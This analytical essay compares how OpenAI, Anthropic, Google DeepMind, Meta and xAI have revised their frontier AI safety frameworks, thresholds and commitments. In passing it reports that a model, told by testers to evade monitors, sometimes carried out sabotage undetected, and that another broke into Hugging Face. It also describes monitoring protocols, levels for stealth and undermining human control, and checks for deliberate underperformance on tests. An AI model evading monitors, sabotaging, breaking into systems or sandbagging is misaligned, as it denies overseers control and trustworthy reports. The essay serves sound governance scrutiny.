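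OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first public warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to exceed its authority but harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. This is worrying because monitoring is central to the new protections. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the finding on the day of release.

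Both sides can cite this episode. The Critical threshold made OpenAI slow down even though this required a considerable sacrifice, which is what an if-then commitment is supposed to do. But the framework specified little beyond the threshold itself, and OpenAI wrote most of its response after the threshold was triggered.

### Rules in blog posts

The most detailed part of that response was the monitoring rule of 18 August. OpenAI requires monitoring of any model at least as capable as Sol during reinforcement learning (training by reward) and during evaluations in which the model can use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within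 another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of the model with tools.

The overhead of roughly 20 percent applies only to the computing power that runs the monitored models, not to OpenAI's total. The company had reason to accept it after one of its models broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reported that nobody had been monitoring that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

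The rule effectively created a new threshold. OpenAI had rated Sol as High in cybersecurity, so "Sol or above" falls somewhere between High and Critical. Version 2 doesn't include this level, so someone who read only the framework wouldn't know that OpenAI had attached one of its most expensive safeguards to that level.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called fully developed safety cases an aspiration and offered some initial guidelines. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would independently assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. Two days later, OpenAI published *Managing frontier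 AI risk*, on safeguards from research through to public release.

The outside assessments partly restore the independent audits that OpenAI promised in the beta. In version 2, OpenAI reduced that promise to outside testing that it would arrange when it thought this was warranted and feasible. The new programme may well be better than the original promise, since the assessors work on site and the protocols cover conflicts of interest and publication. But it began as a pilot, and OpenAI can end it without amending the framework.

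### The rewrite that hasn't appeared

OpenAI wants its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together, but it appears not to have published a successor by early December. In the September post, OpenAI said it was working on "a framework to codify these practices", but did not make clear whether this meant version 3 of the Preparedness Framework or another document.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and Constantin both describe most of the existing text as dating from 2023. The basic design does date from then, with dangerous abilities triggering safeguards and an internal group advising the leadership, but OpenAI replaced the levels, the scoring and much of the list of tracked risks in 2025. The rewrite will probably have to change the design as well, because the 2023 and 2025 versions both concentrate on what a model can do and what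 must happen before its release, while many of the rules OpenAI wrote in 2026 concern its own training environments.

### Anthropic's additions outside the RSP

Anthropic amends its main policy far more often than OpenAI does, but it also splits its commitments across several documents. A footnote in the RSP leaves legal duties to separate documents, so Anthropic can change what it publishes for regulators without issuing a new version of the policy. OpenAI's two frameworks are divided in a similar way.

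Anthropic also updates the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap on the Roadmap's own page. When the company met its goal for testing its weapons filters, it recorded this in the Roadmap's updates and did not change the RSP. This makes sense for a goal with a date, which needs revising as soon as the company meets or misses it. But a redline of the RSP would also not show whether Anthropic had postponed a goal or made it easier.

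The most important case is the November delay and release pause, which Amodei announced in a policy essay. The RSP did not require either step, and Anthropic did not amend it to include them. Someone who read only version 3.4 in early December would have learned that the company might "strongly consider" a pause in some circumstances, but not that one was under way.

Anthropic would have to disclose a decision to end the pause early if its promise in the RSP to report noteworthy changes also covers the essay. That depends on how broadly Anthropic reads its own wording.

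### What separate documents make easier and harder

There are good reasons not to put everything in one framework. A legal document has to use the law's definitions, which may not fit a company's own view of the risk, so a document that covers both has to explain two sets of thresholds. Technical rules also go out of date quickly, and OpenAI would have been unwise to leave its models unmonitored until version 3 was finished.

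Speed is a better reason for first publishing a rule in a post than for keeping it there. Anthropic published five versions of the RSP between February and July 2026. In August, OpenAI could have adopted a one-page amendment adding the new monitoring to the framework until the full rewrite was ready. OpenAI's procedure requires only a recommendation from the advisory group and a decision by the leadership.

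As things stand, a reader who wants to know OpenAI's rules for a model like Astra has to assemble them from several places.

| Rule | Where it is | Date | How OpenAI can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at Critical until a standard exists | Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Review by the advisory group, then a decision by the leadership |
| Address harmful manipulation | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Changelog within 30 days if the change is material |
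| Monitor training with tools at Sol level or above | Blog post | 18 August 2026 | No procedure stated |
| Test alignment before internal use | Safety overview for Astra | 3 September 2026 | No procedure stated |
| Document safety before continuing training runs | Blog post with guidelines | 28 September 2026 | OpenAI expects the guidelines to evolve |

The wording of the posts adds to the uncertainty, because outsiders have to guess whether a post makes a commitment or only reports current practice. When OpenAI wrote in August that it "now" required stronger isolation for risky software, it described its practice at the time, and the sentence would still be true if OpenAI dropped that practice next year. The framework's rules at least apply to future models until OpenAI amends them.

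A short index in each framework would solve much of this. It could list every outside document that contains a current commitment, with the dates the document was published and last changed. The company could still announce urgent measures in a post. To write the index, the company would also have to decide which statements it intends to be held to.

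## New tiers and risk areas on an old structure: Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind keeps its framework in a single document, while OpenAI and Anthropic have spread their commitments over several. Each of the three updates to the Frontier Safety Framework added a risk area or a new kind of threshold, and the text grew from 7 pages in May 2024 to 20 in April 2026. But the framework still has seven capability levels, the same number it started with, because Google DeepMind has removed as many as it has added.

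The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Rijo reported this update in September, when it was still the newest edition. The company's *Frontier Safety* web page lists all four versions, and version 3.1 links to the three older texts, so anyone can compare them.

### Critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) by working out how a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities the model would need. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. A model that crosses the threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If the model has reached the CCL, the company needs a safety case before release, which is a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An internal governance body has to approve the safety case.

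Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". TCLs require safeguards and a risk assessment before release, but no safety case. They differ from alert thresholds, which only warn that a critical level may be near.

One of the two tracked levels concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and differs from the critical level for the same weapons mainly in the scale of the harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of GovAI's staff, objects that the company doesn't explain how it separates significant harm from severe harm. An attack that killed 200 people could count as either, and the classification would determine whether Google DeepMind needs a safety case. OpenAI does give a figure, in the thousands of deaths.

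The other tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

The table shows how many levels each version contains.

| Risk area | May 2024 (1.0) | February 2025 (2.0) | September 2025 (3.0) | April 2026 (3.1) |
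|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining resources and self-copying | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological weapons, later all CBRN | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 critical, 1 tracked |
| Cyberattacks | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Speeding up or automating AI research | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Undermining human control | 0 | 2 | 2, illustrative | 1 tracked |
| Harmful manipulation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Google DeepMind added four levels and removed four. It also reworded every level that survived from the first version.

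### Version 2.0 and the loss of a testing schedule

In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time their effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It planned to design the warning tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach a critical level. This left almost no margin. If a critical level lies at 600 units, the tests trigger at 100, and a model that is tested at 99 units without triggering them is next due for testing at 594. Under Anthropic's fourfold interval, the same model would have been due at 396.

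*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, an early critique, addressed a version that at least included specific numbers. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) omits both the sixfold and the three-month figures. The company wrote instead that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly".

Version 2.0 also made the security rules more specific. The first version described five levels of security without matching them to dangerous abilities. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind recommended RAND's SL2 for models at the weapons and cyberattack levels, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that automate it. It isn't clear that choosing SL2 lowered the standard. The mildest upgrade described in 2024 roughly matched RAND's third level, but Google DeepMind had never assigned that upgrade to any threshold, and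 it took the comparison from an earlier RAND paper.

The update extended the weapons level from biology to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but removed a level for models that help PhD-level experts develop new biological threats. The remaining level covered only "low-resourced" actors, and Google DeepMind later widened it to "low to medium resourced" ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for new weapons made by skilled people, but Google DeepMind no longer does. The company gave no reason for the removal in the text of the update. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) listed the security recommendations, a more consistent procedure for safeguards and an approach to deceptive AI as the key updates, but not the removal.

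### Where the autonomy level went

Version 1.0 had a critical level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind explained the removal of this level in a footnote to version 2.0, which it did not do for the biology level. It wrote that the new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk, and that misuse of such a model called for SL2 security but no special safeguards on release. A coder could reasonably label this change "moved".

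The company then weakened the section to which it had moved the risk. Version 2.0 called automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning "an effective mitigation" for models at the first of two misalignment levels. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called it "one possible mitigation", labelled the whole section "illustrative only", and included no criteria there for deciding whether a risk was acceptable. A model that could copy itself across rented servers would have met a critical level sixteen months earlier, but was now covered, at best, by an illustrative section. The scale of this change is easy to miss when comparing only consecutive versions, because neither moving the risk to an exploratory section nor making that section more cautious looks drastic.

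Version 3.1 fixed some of this. Google DeepMind turned the first misalignment level into the tracked level for stealth, with almost the same wording, and promised periodic risk assessments for models that reach it, which would also cover risky uses inside the company. It didn't restore self-copying as an ability to test for. It also removed the second misalignment level, which was for models that could undermine human control undetected even while the company monitored their reasoning. Such a model would still meet the tracked level, but the framework no longer requires Google DeepMind to recognise when monitoring has stopped working.

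Anthropic had turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint in October 2024, and OpenAI stopped tracking self-replication in April 2025. All three companies relaxed their treatment of this danger within six months. They may have learned the same thing about it, or one company's change may have made it easier for the others to follow.

### From "could" to "has been"

Harmful manipulation, new in version 3.0, is the clearest addition to the framework. A model reaches this critical level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind added it five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. It also extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that reach a critical level for AI research, and required review before any external release of a model at a critical level. Version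 2.0 had required review only before general public releases.

It removed a level for models that drastically cut the cost of complete cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations. The remaining level covers help with "high impact" attacks. A model that made it cheap to launch thousands of small attacks on clinics and schools might not reach that level unless the company counted their combined damage.

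Google DeepMind also changed when the first AI research level applies. In version 1.0, a model reached this level if it "could significantly accelerate" research when widely used, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 required that the model "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 requires that the model "has been used" to do so, relative to "historical rates", so the threshold applies only after the acceleration has happened. Version 3.0 also drops the example figure and the fixed baseline. If progress doubles and stays at that rate for several years, the company could therefore treat the doubled rate as historical.

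One argument for the new wording is that Google DeepMind can more easily observe whether its research has sped up than predict whether a model could speed it up. Anthropic has struggled with its own version of this threshold. The alert threshold should also provide some warning. Still, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions, and that word doesn't fit a change that removed the only number.

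### Pauses and other developers

In 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests, if a model reached the warning point before safeguards were ready. In version 2.0, its response "may involve" a hold, and version 3.0 doesn't mention one.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* nevertheless counts version 3.0 among the eight frameworks with conditions for halting development. This is defensible because version 3.0 treats adequate security as a condition for developing a dangerous model further. But Google DeepMind no longer describes what it would do if the condition weren't met, and it can meet the condition by judging its existing security adequate.

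Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had no wording about other developers. In version 2.0, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones, which could have excused it from any part of the framework. It deleted that sentence in version 3.0, a change that, taken alone, strengthened the framework.

In the same update, however, the company let rivals' protections affect its decisions about individual models. When it judges whether a model is safe enough to release, it can now count the lack of safeguards on similar public models in the model's favour, since its own model would then add little risk. It can also treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. Unlike OpenAI under its competitor clause, it doesn't have to disclose that it has relied on a rival's weak safeguards or security.

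Google DeepMind loosened a related exception. Under version 2.0, it might adjust its recommended security if, for example, a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Under version 3.0, the example only required comparable public models to have weaker security. If a rival released a poorly protected model and criminals used it in a devastating attack, the old example would no longer justify lower security for a similar Google model, but the new one still would. Because both are only examples, neither strictly limits the company's discretion.

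Google DeepMind did remove one source of what the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep. Version 2.0 used the AI tools of 2024 as the baseline for measuring how much a model helps with cyberattacks. Since version 3.0, the baseline for every misuse level has been a world without generative AI, so rivals' releases can't make a dangerous ability look ordinary. Those releases can still reduce the safeguards Google DeepMind thinks it needs once a model has that ability.

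### The changes in version 3.1

Version 3.1 is the first edition of the framework to include a changelog of substantive changes. Google DeepMind had summarised earlier updates in its announcements. A comparison with version 3.0 shows at least nine changes to the framework's obligations and recommendations. The table labels these changes on a middle reading.

| Change in version 3.1 | Label | In the changelog? |
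|---|---|---|
| New tracked level for CBRN weapons | Added | Yes |
| First misalignment level becomes a tracked level with duties attached | Strengthened | Yes |
| Second misalignment level disappears | Removed | Only in general terms |
| Recommended security for misuse levels rises from 2 to "2+" | Strengthened | Yes |
| Conditions for accepting a risk are no longer introduced as examples | Strengthened | Only in general terms |
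| An upgraded model needs a new assessment in fewer cases | Weakened | Only in general terms |
| Low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers, may skip the assessment | Weakened | Only in general terms |
| Rules on internal use cover "high-risk" instead of "large scale" use | Redefined | No |
| The company must review the framework yearly, no longer update it | Weakened | No |

Only one of the nine changes is a pure addition, so the update that introduced a new tier was still mostly revision. Three changes strengthened the framework and three weakened it, but the ones that strengthened it matter more. Security Level 2+ adds dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks, round-the-clock incident response and other measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. Anthropic, by contrast, exempted itself in May 2025 from guarding against insiders with access to its models. Level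 2+ is still a recommendation, though, and Google DeepMind can decide that something less is adequate.

In one example of layering, Google DeepMind raised the recommended security for the cyberattack level but kept its old explanation that higher levels of security and their negative effects on innovation "are likely not warranted".

Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, an upgraded model needed another risk assessment if it had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better. Now it needs one only if the company also believes that the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Version 3.0 already allowed the company to reuse an assessment that was "still appropriate", so the practical difference may be small. But the company now makes that judgement before the full assessment, when it knows less about the model.

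The GovAI staff member calls version 3.1 a meaningful improvement, which seems right, but finds the new governance section thin because it doesn't identify who can block a release. Version 2.0 named three internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that could review response plans, but Google DeepMind removed the names in version 3.0. Readers now know less about the company's internal governance than they did in early 2025, although the changelog for 3.1 lists a "description of our internal governance structure" as new.

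The reviewer also welcomes Google DeepMind's apparent decision not to follow OpenAI and Anthropic in writing a separate framework for legal duties. OpenAI's second framework is therefore a clearer case of adding without revising than anything Google DeepMind has done.

### How the tiers work for Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) covered four risk areas and treated misalignment only through "an exploratory approach". Eleven months later, Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon against both critical and tracked levels for loss of control and CBRN weapons. It assessed the model only against critical levels for cyberattacks and manipulation, which have no tracked levels.

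The tracked level for weapons seems to have required little extra work. Google's assessment against it takes up about one page, compared with five for the critical level, as one would expect if the two differ only in the scale of harm. For loss of control, the tracked level takes up about four pages and the critical levels two. This tracked level covers stealth, which is a different ability from speeding up research and so needs its own tests. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but they suggest that the stealth level is the more substantial of the two additions. Manipulation, the newest critical level, has the longest assessment, at about eleven pages.

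Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it did find that some parts of the work "are getting automated", with people still involved. The lack of acceleration is directly relevant to the current threshold, which depends on whether progress has in fact sped up. The partial automation would have mattered more under the 2024 wording, because it is evidence about what a model could do if the company used it more widely.

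Google also went further than its framework requires. The report has sections on independent outside testing for all three kinds of misuse, although version 3.1 commits Google to involving outsiders only where appropriate or as needed. For weapons, Google examined whether the model recognised tests and deliberately did badly on them, which the framework doesn't mention. These checks are useful, but Google could leave them out of its next report without amending the framework.

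### Meta and xAI

The record for Meta and xAI is too short to show whether they add to their frameworks or revise them. METR's December 2025 survey covers one text from each company and gives no version number for either, so it doesn't show how many versions came before.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not AI research or loss of control. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. The framework defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic plan. A model stops being unique once a rival releases one that can do the same, so Meta's promise could weaken without any change to the text, even though the framework has no competitor clause.

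xAI has at least changed the name it uses. METR's survey lists its Risk Management Framework, which sets out numerical thresholds that xAI "may utilize" for malicious use and loss of control. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) referred instead to a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework from 2025. The new name is close to "frontier AI framework", the term in California's law, so xAI may have written it to comply.

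The model card suggests some continuity, since xAI still organised its safety tests around malicious use and loss of control. It used the newer framework for a separate assessment of weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. METR's summary of the older text doesn't list manipulation, so manipulation may be an added risk area. But the card doesn't show whether the newer framework replaced or supplements the older one, or whether xAI kept the older text online. If xAI did replace the older framework, a reader who looked only for new versions of the Risk Management Framework could wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

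## What layered changes do to internal consistency

A clause in a safety framework can change in effect when the company redefines a term it relies on, even if no one edits the clause itself. The clearest case is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which the company worded three different ways between February and July 2026, while several of its promises about outside review and delay depended on it. In November the company concluded that it had met the threshold, but readers of its Responsible Scaling Policy couldn't tell which of those promises applied.

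### One definition and the obligations that use it

In version 3.4, Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model crosses the automated-research threshold. The term appears in the rule on outside review and in two of the three commitments about competitors. Raising the threshold therefore affects that rule and both of those commitments, though not always in the same direction.

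| Obligation | How it uses "highly capable" | Effect of a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report | The report must cover such a model | Fewer reports need a review |
| Delay when Anthropic has a clear lead | Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and no competitor is close to one | Anthropic gets there later, but its lead is easier to show |
| Match the safety of careful competitors | The term decides which competitors count and which Anthropic models the duty covers | The duty covers fewer models, but fewer competitors have to be careful |
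| Try to match a single better safeguard | Not at all | None |

Suppose AI has made Anthropic's progress 2.2 times as fast as before and its two rivals' progress 1.4 times as fast. With a threshold of 1.3, all three companies would have highly capable models, and Anthropic would have to match its rivals' safety only if both could show that their models were safe. With a threshold of 2, only Anthropic would have such a model. If its rivals weren't about to catch up, it would have to delay until it had a strong argument for safety. The higher threshold would make Anthropic's duty to delay stricter but outside reviews rarer.

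### Three definitions in five months

The first definition, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was short. A model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic fixed the baseline but didn't explain how to treat other influences on the pace, such as a chip shortage.

Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added the test of whether models could replace the company's whole research staff. It also changed the other test to measure how fast AI capabilities as a whole were improving, instead of what a model could do. For that test to be met, Anthropic now had to "observe or expect" twice the progress it would expect without much help from AI. In July, version 3.4 added a comparison with the fastest progress Anthropic had sustained over at least three generations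 of models without such help.

| Version | What has to double | Compared with | Will the trend bring further acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | The pace a model could make possible | The pace of 2018 to 2024 | Not part of the test |
| 3.1 | The overall pace, observed or expected | The pace expected without much AI help | It "could" |
| 3.4 | The overall pace, observed or expected | That pace and the fastest sustained pace without much AI help | It "seems likely to" |

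A footnote in version 3.1 warns that doubling the rate of progress isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity. In the earlier example, where computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, doubling progress means 81-fold growth in a year instead of 9-fold. Suppose AI tools let researchers find efficiency gains twice as fast while the supply of chips grows as before. Efficiency then improves 9-fold (3 × 3) and computing power 3-fold, for a combined 27-fold gain, which is only a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold with the same chips, researchers would have to improve efficiency 27-fold, or fit three normal years of efficiency gains into one.

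The July comparison deals with a different problem. Suppose growth in computing power stalls, so that effective scale would grow only threefold a year without AI, but AI tools keep it growing at the usual ninefold. Since 9 is 3 squared, progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. That is enough under version 3.1 but not under version 3.4, because ninefold growth is the normal pace.

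Anthropic explained that in such a case the slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling out the help from AI. It wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors at an increasing rate. The new wording suits that purpose but fits the rule on outside review less well. If AI systems are doing much of a company's research, outsiders have good reason to check its risk assessment whether or not chips are scarce.

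The change from "could" to "seems likely to" also makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic doesn't mention it in the changelog, which discusses only the case where overall progress is constant or slowing.

The competitor commitments also became harder to apply. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could at least have tested a rival's released model and judged how much it might speed up research. Now it needs to know how fast the rival's capabilities are improving and how fast they would have improved without AI. METR tried to answer this kind of question about Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, and still called their main estimate highly uncertain. Anthropic is unlikely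 to get similar access to OpenAI. Both commitments require "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, so the new definition made them less likely to apply even though Anthropic did not change their wording.

### An estimate just below two

Anthropic used the July definition in its August Risk Report and concluded that it had not met the threshold. SiliconANGLE quoted the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason was that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements in its models, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

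In the public report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

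METR was right about this, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. By the numbers in Anthropic's footnote, effective scale grows about 76-fold in a year at 1.97 times the normal pace and 81-fold at twice the normal pace. METR's separate estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which corresponds to yearly growth of between 27-fold and about 470-fold.

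METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. That second statement expressed uncertainty, since most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed it (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

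The answer also depends on whether progress is compared with the historical pace or with the pace without AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times the historical pace, AI would then be responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would be 1.18. Anthropic would be moving only 1.9 ÷ 1.18 = 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI. Version 3.4 requires a doubling on both comparisons, so by this rough calculation Anthropic was near the threshold on the first and well short on the second.

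Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, summarised the test as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. On METR's figures, that is the easier comparison to meet. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, and the estimates were rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that adding recent internal models had raised the figure from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

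### A threshold met before any model had crossed it

Within nine days in November, Anthropic made three statements about the threshold. On 2 November it warned investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" it. On 9 November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the system card (the safety report published with a new model) that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus again and announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

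As Zinner points out, the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of Anthropic's research. The evidence on Mythos 5.2 fits this reading. METR (2026) tested the model before its release and thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was a substantial improvement on Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Suppose Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times the old pace in November and forecast 2.3 times once its next models were helping with the research. Anthropic would then expect the old pace to double, and that expectation is enough under the policy, even though no existing model had produced a doubling.

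Counting expected progress makes the threshold more useful for safety, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already finished. Anthropic admitted in the 2 November filing that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. Google DeepMind has made the opposite change, and its corresponding level now applies only after a model "has been used" to speed up progress.

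The drawback is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic also didn't specify in the filing which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

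The announcement also leaves Anthropic's obligations unclear. The rule on outside review depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. If only future models will cross it, the next Risk Report won't cover a highly capable model, and Anthropic won't need an outside review however much it redacts. If the models behind the current trend count as having crossed it, Anthropic will need one. The promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead is worded more broadly and applies if the company "will imminently develop" a highly capable model. Anthropic could therefore have to delay, if it also had clear evidence of a lead, without having to get its report reviewed.

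This problem could hardly have arisen under version 3.0, because Anthropic had to find a model capable of doubling the pace before it could say it had reached the threshold. Anthropic later changed the test from a model's ability to the company's overall progress, but kept the rule that a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold.

The threshold may be relevant to models other than Mythos 5.2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than the Mythos model available at the time. Zinner noticed that the second amendment omitted the earlier filing's statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic might have deleted the statement because it was reconsidering one of its models, or only because the statement fit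 poorly with the new announcement. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more.

A required review would give outsiders more freedom than some voluntary reviews have. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their assessment, though it removed nothing. Under the RSP's procedure, reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like. They must also assess whether the company's redactions are reasonable. Confidential information includes a model's architecture, cost and size, so even a required review might leave the public without some of the most useful evidence.

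### Leftovers and repairs

Version 3.4 contains at least one outdated statement. In that version, Anthropic changed the detailed rules to allow Risk Reports a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, but the introduction still describes the reports as covering the safety of Anthropic's models "at the time of publication". The detailed rules presumably take priority, so the mistake matters little, but someone who read only the introduction would think the reports were more current than they have to be.

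A more important mismatch is in the definition of the threshold, between its general description and the tests that follow. The description, kept from version 3.0, covers AI systems that can automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large teams of top researchers. In the example with stalled computing power, the AI systems might well fit this description because they greatly speed up the research, but they would fail the July test. Anthropic makes clear in the changelog that it would not consider the threshold met in such a case. A reader therefore needs the changelog to interpret the rule, even though a changelog is only supposed to summarize edits.

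Anthropic has also repaired some inconsistencies. Version 3.0 defined "highly capable" in full in the rule on outside review and repeated the numerical test in the table of thresholds. Keeping both copies would have meant making every later edit twice, and missing one would have created two different thresholds. Version 3.1 replaced the definition in the rule with a reference to the table. The table still refers readers to the rule for the definition, so the two passages now refer to each other, but this is harmless because the table contains the tests.

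In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), AI Safety Levels (ASLs) named full sets of required safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic stopped using them for future safeguards because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid, but it kept them as labels for its existing protections. An appendix explains the new meaning. Without it, a reader might reasonably look for an ASL-4 standard that Anthropic no longer plans to write.

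Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections still relies on the old label. Version 2.2 contained the full ASL-3 standard, but version 3.4 gives only a short description and a link to the May 2025 announcement. Anyone checking whether the protections have weakened therefore has to start from documents outside the current policy.

Anthropic also prevents conflicts within the policy with a footnote stating that its own column in the table of thresholds is only a summary, without "any separate or additional plans". This matters most for automated research. According to the column, Anthropic will publish Risk Reports on its progress at that threshold "subject to external review", with no mention of redactions. The detailed rule requires external review only if the report is heavily redacted, and the footnote suggests that this narrower rule applies.

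The same footnote affects the rest of that column, where Anthropic writes that it "will" complete ambitious security projects and keep central logs of all critical AI development. These plans come partly from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals aren't binding. The footnote makes the policy more consistent, but by weakening the commitments in the table. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by writing "aims to" where it meant a goal.

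### Whether the editing or the concept is to blame

Repeated editing could have produced these inconsistencies if Anthropic changed a rule and left the text around it in place. Alternatively, automated research may be hard to define, and each edit may have brought Anthropic closer to a good definition. Both explanations are partly right, but they account for different problems.

Rewriting the policy from scratch wouldn't solve the measurement problem, because the concept requires an estimate of how fast AI would have improved without AI's help, which nobody can observe. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmark scores, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Version 3.0's definition looked simpler mainly because it left out difficult cases, some of which the later edits addressed. Without the words "observe or expect", Anthropic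 might have had to wait for another set of benchmark results before announcing that it had met the threshold.

Version 3.0 was newly written, and its two statements of the test agreed. The mismatch between a "highly capable" model and a company-wide trend appeared five weeks later, when Anthropic changed one statement but not the other. Anthropic could have avoided this by checking the few clauses that use the term. The outdated sentence in the introduction has the same cause.

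The comparison also shows that revisions can cause inconsistency, just as additions can. Most of the edits to this threshold were revisions, and the inconsistency arose because Anthropic changed a definition without changing the rules that depended on it. Deleting text can help, as it did when Anthropic removed the second copy of the definition.

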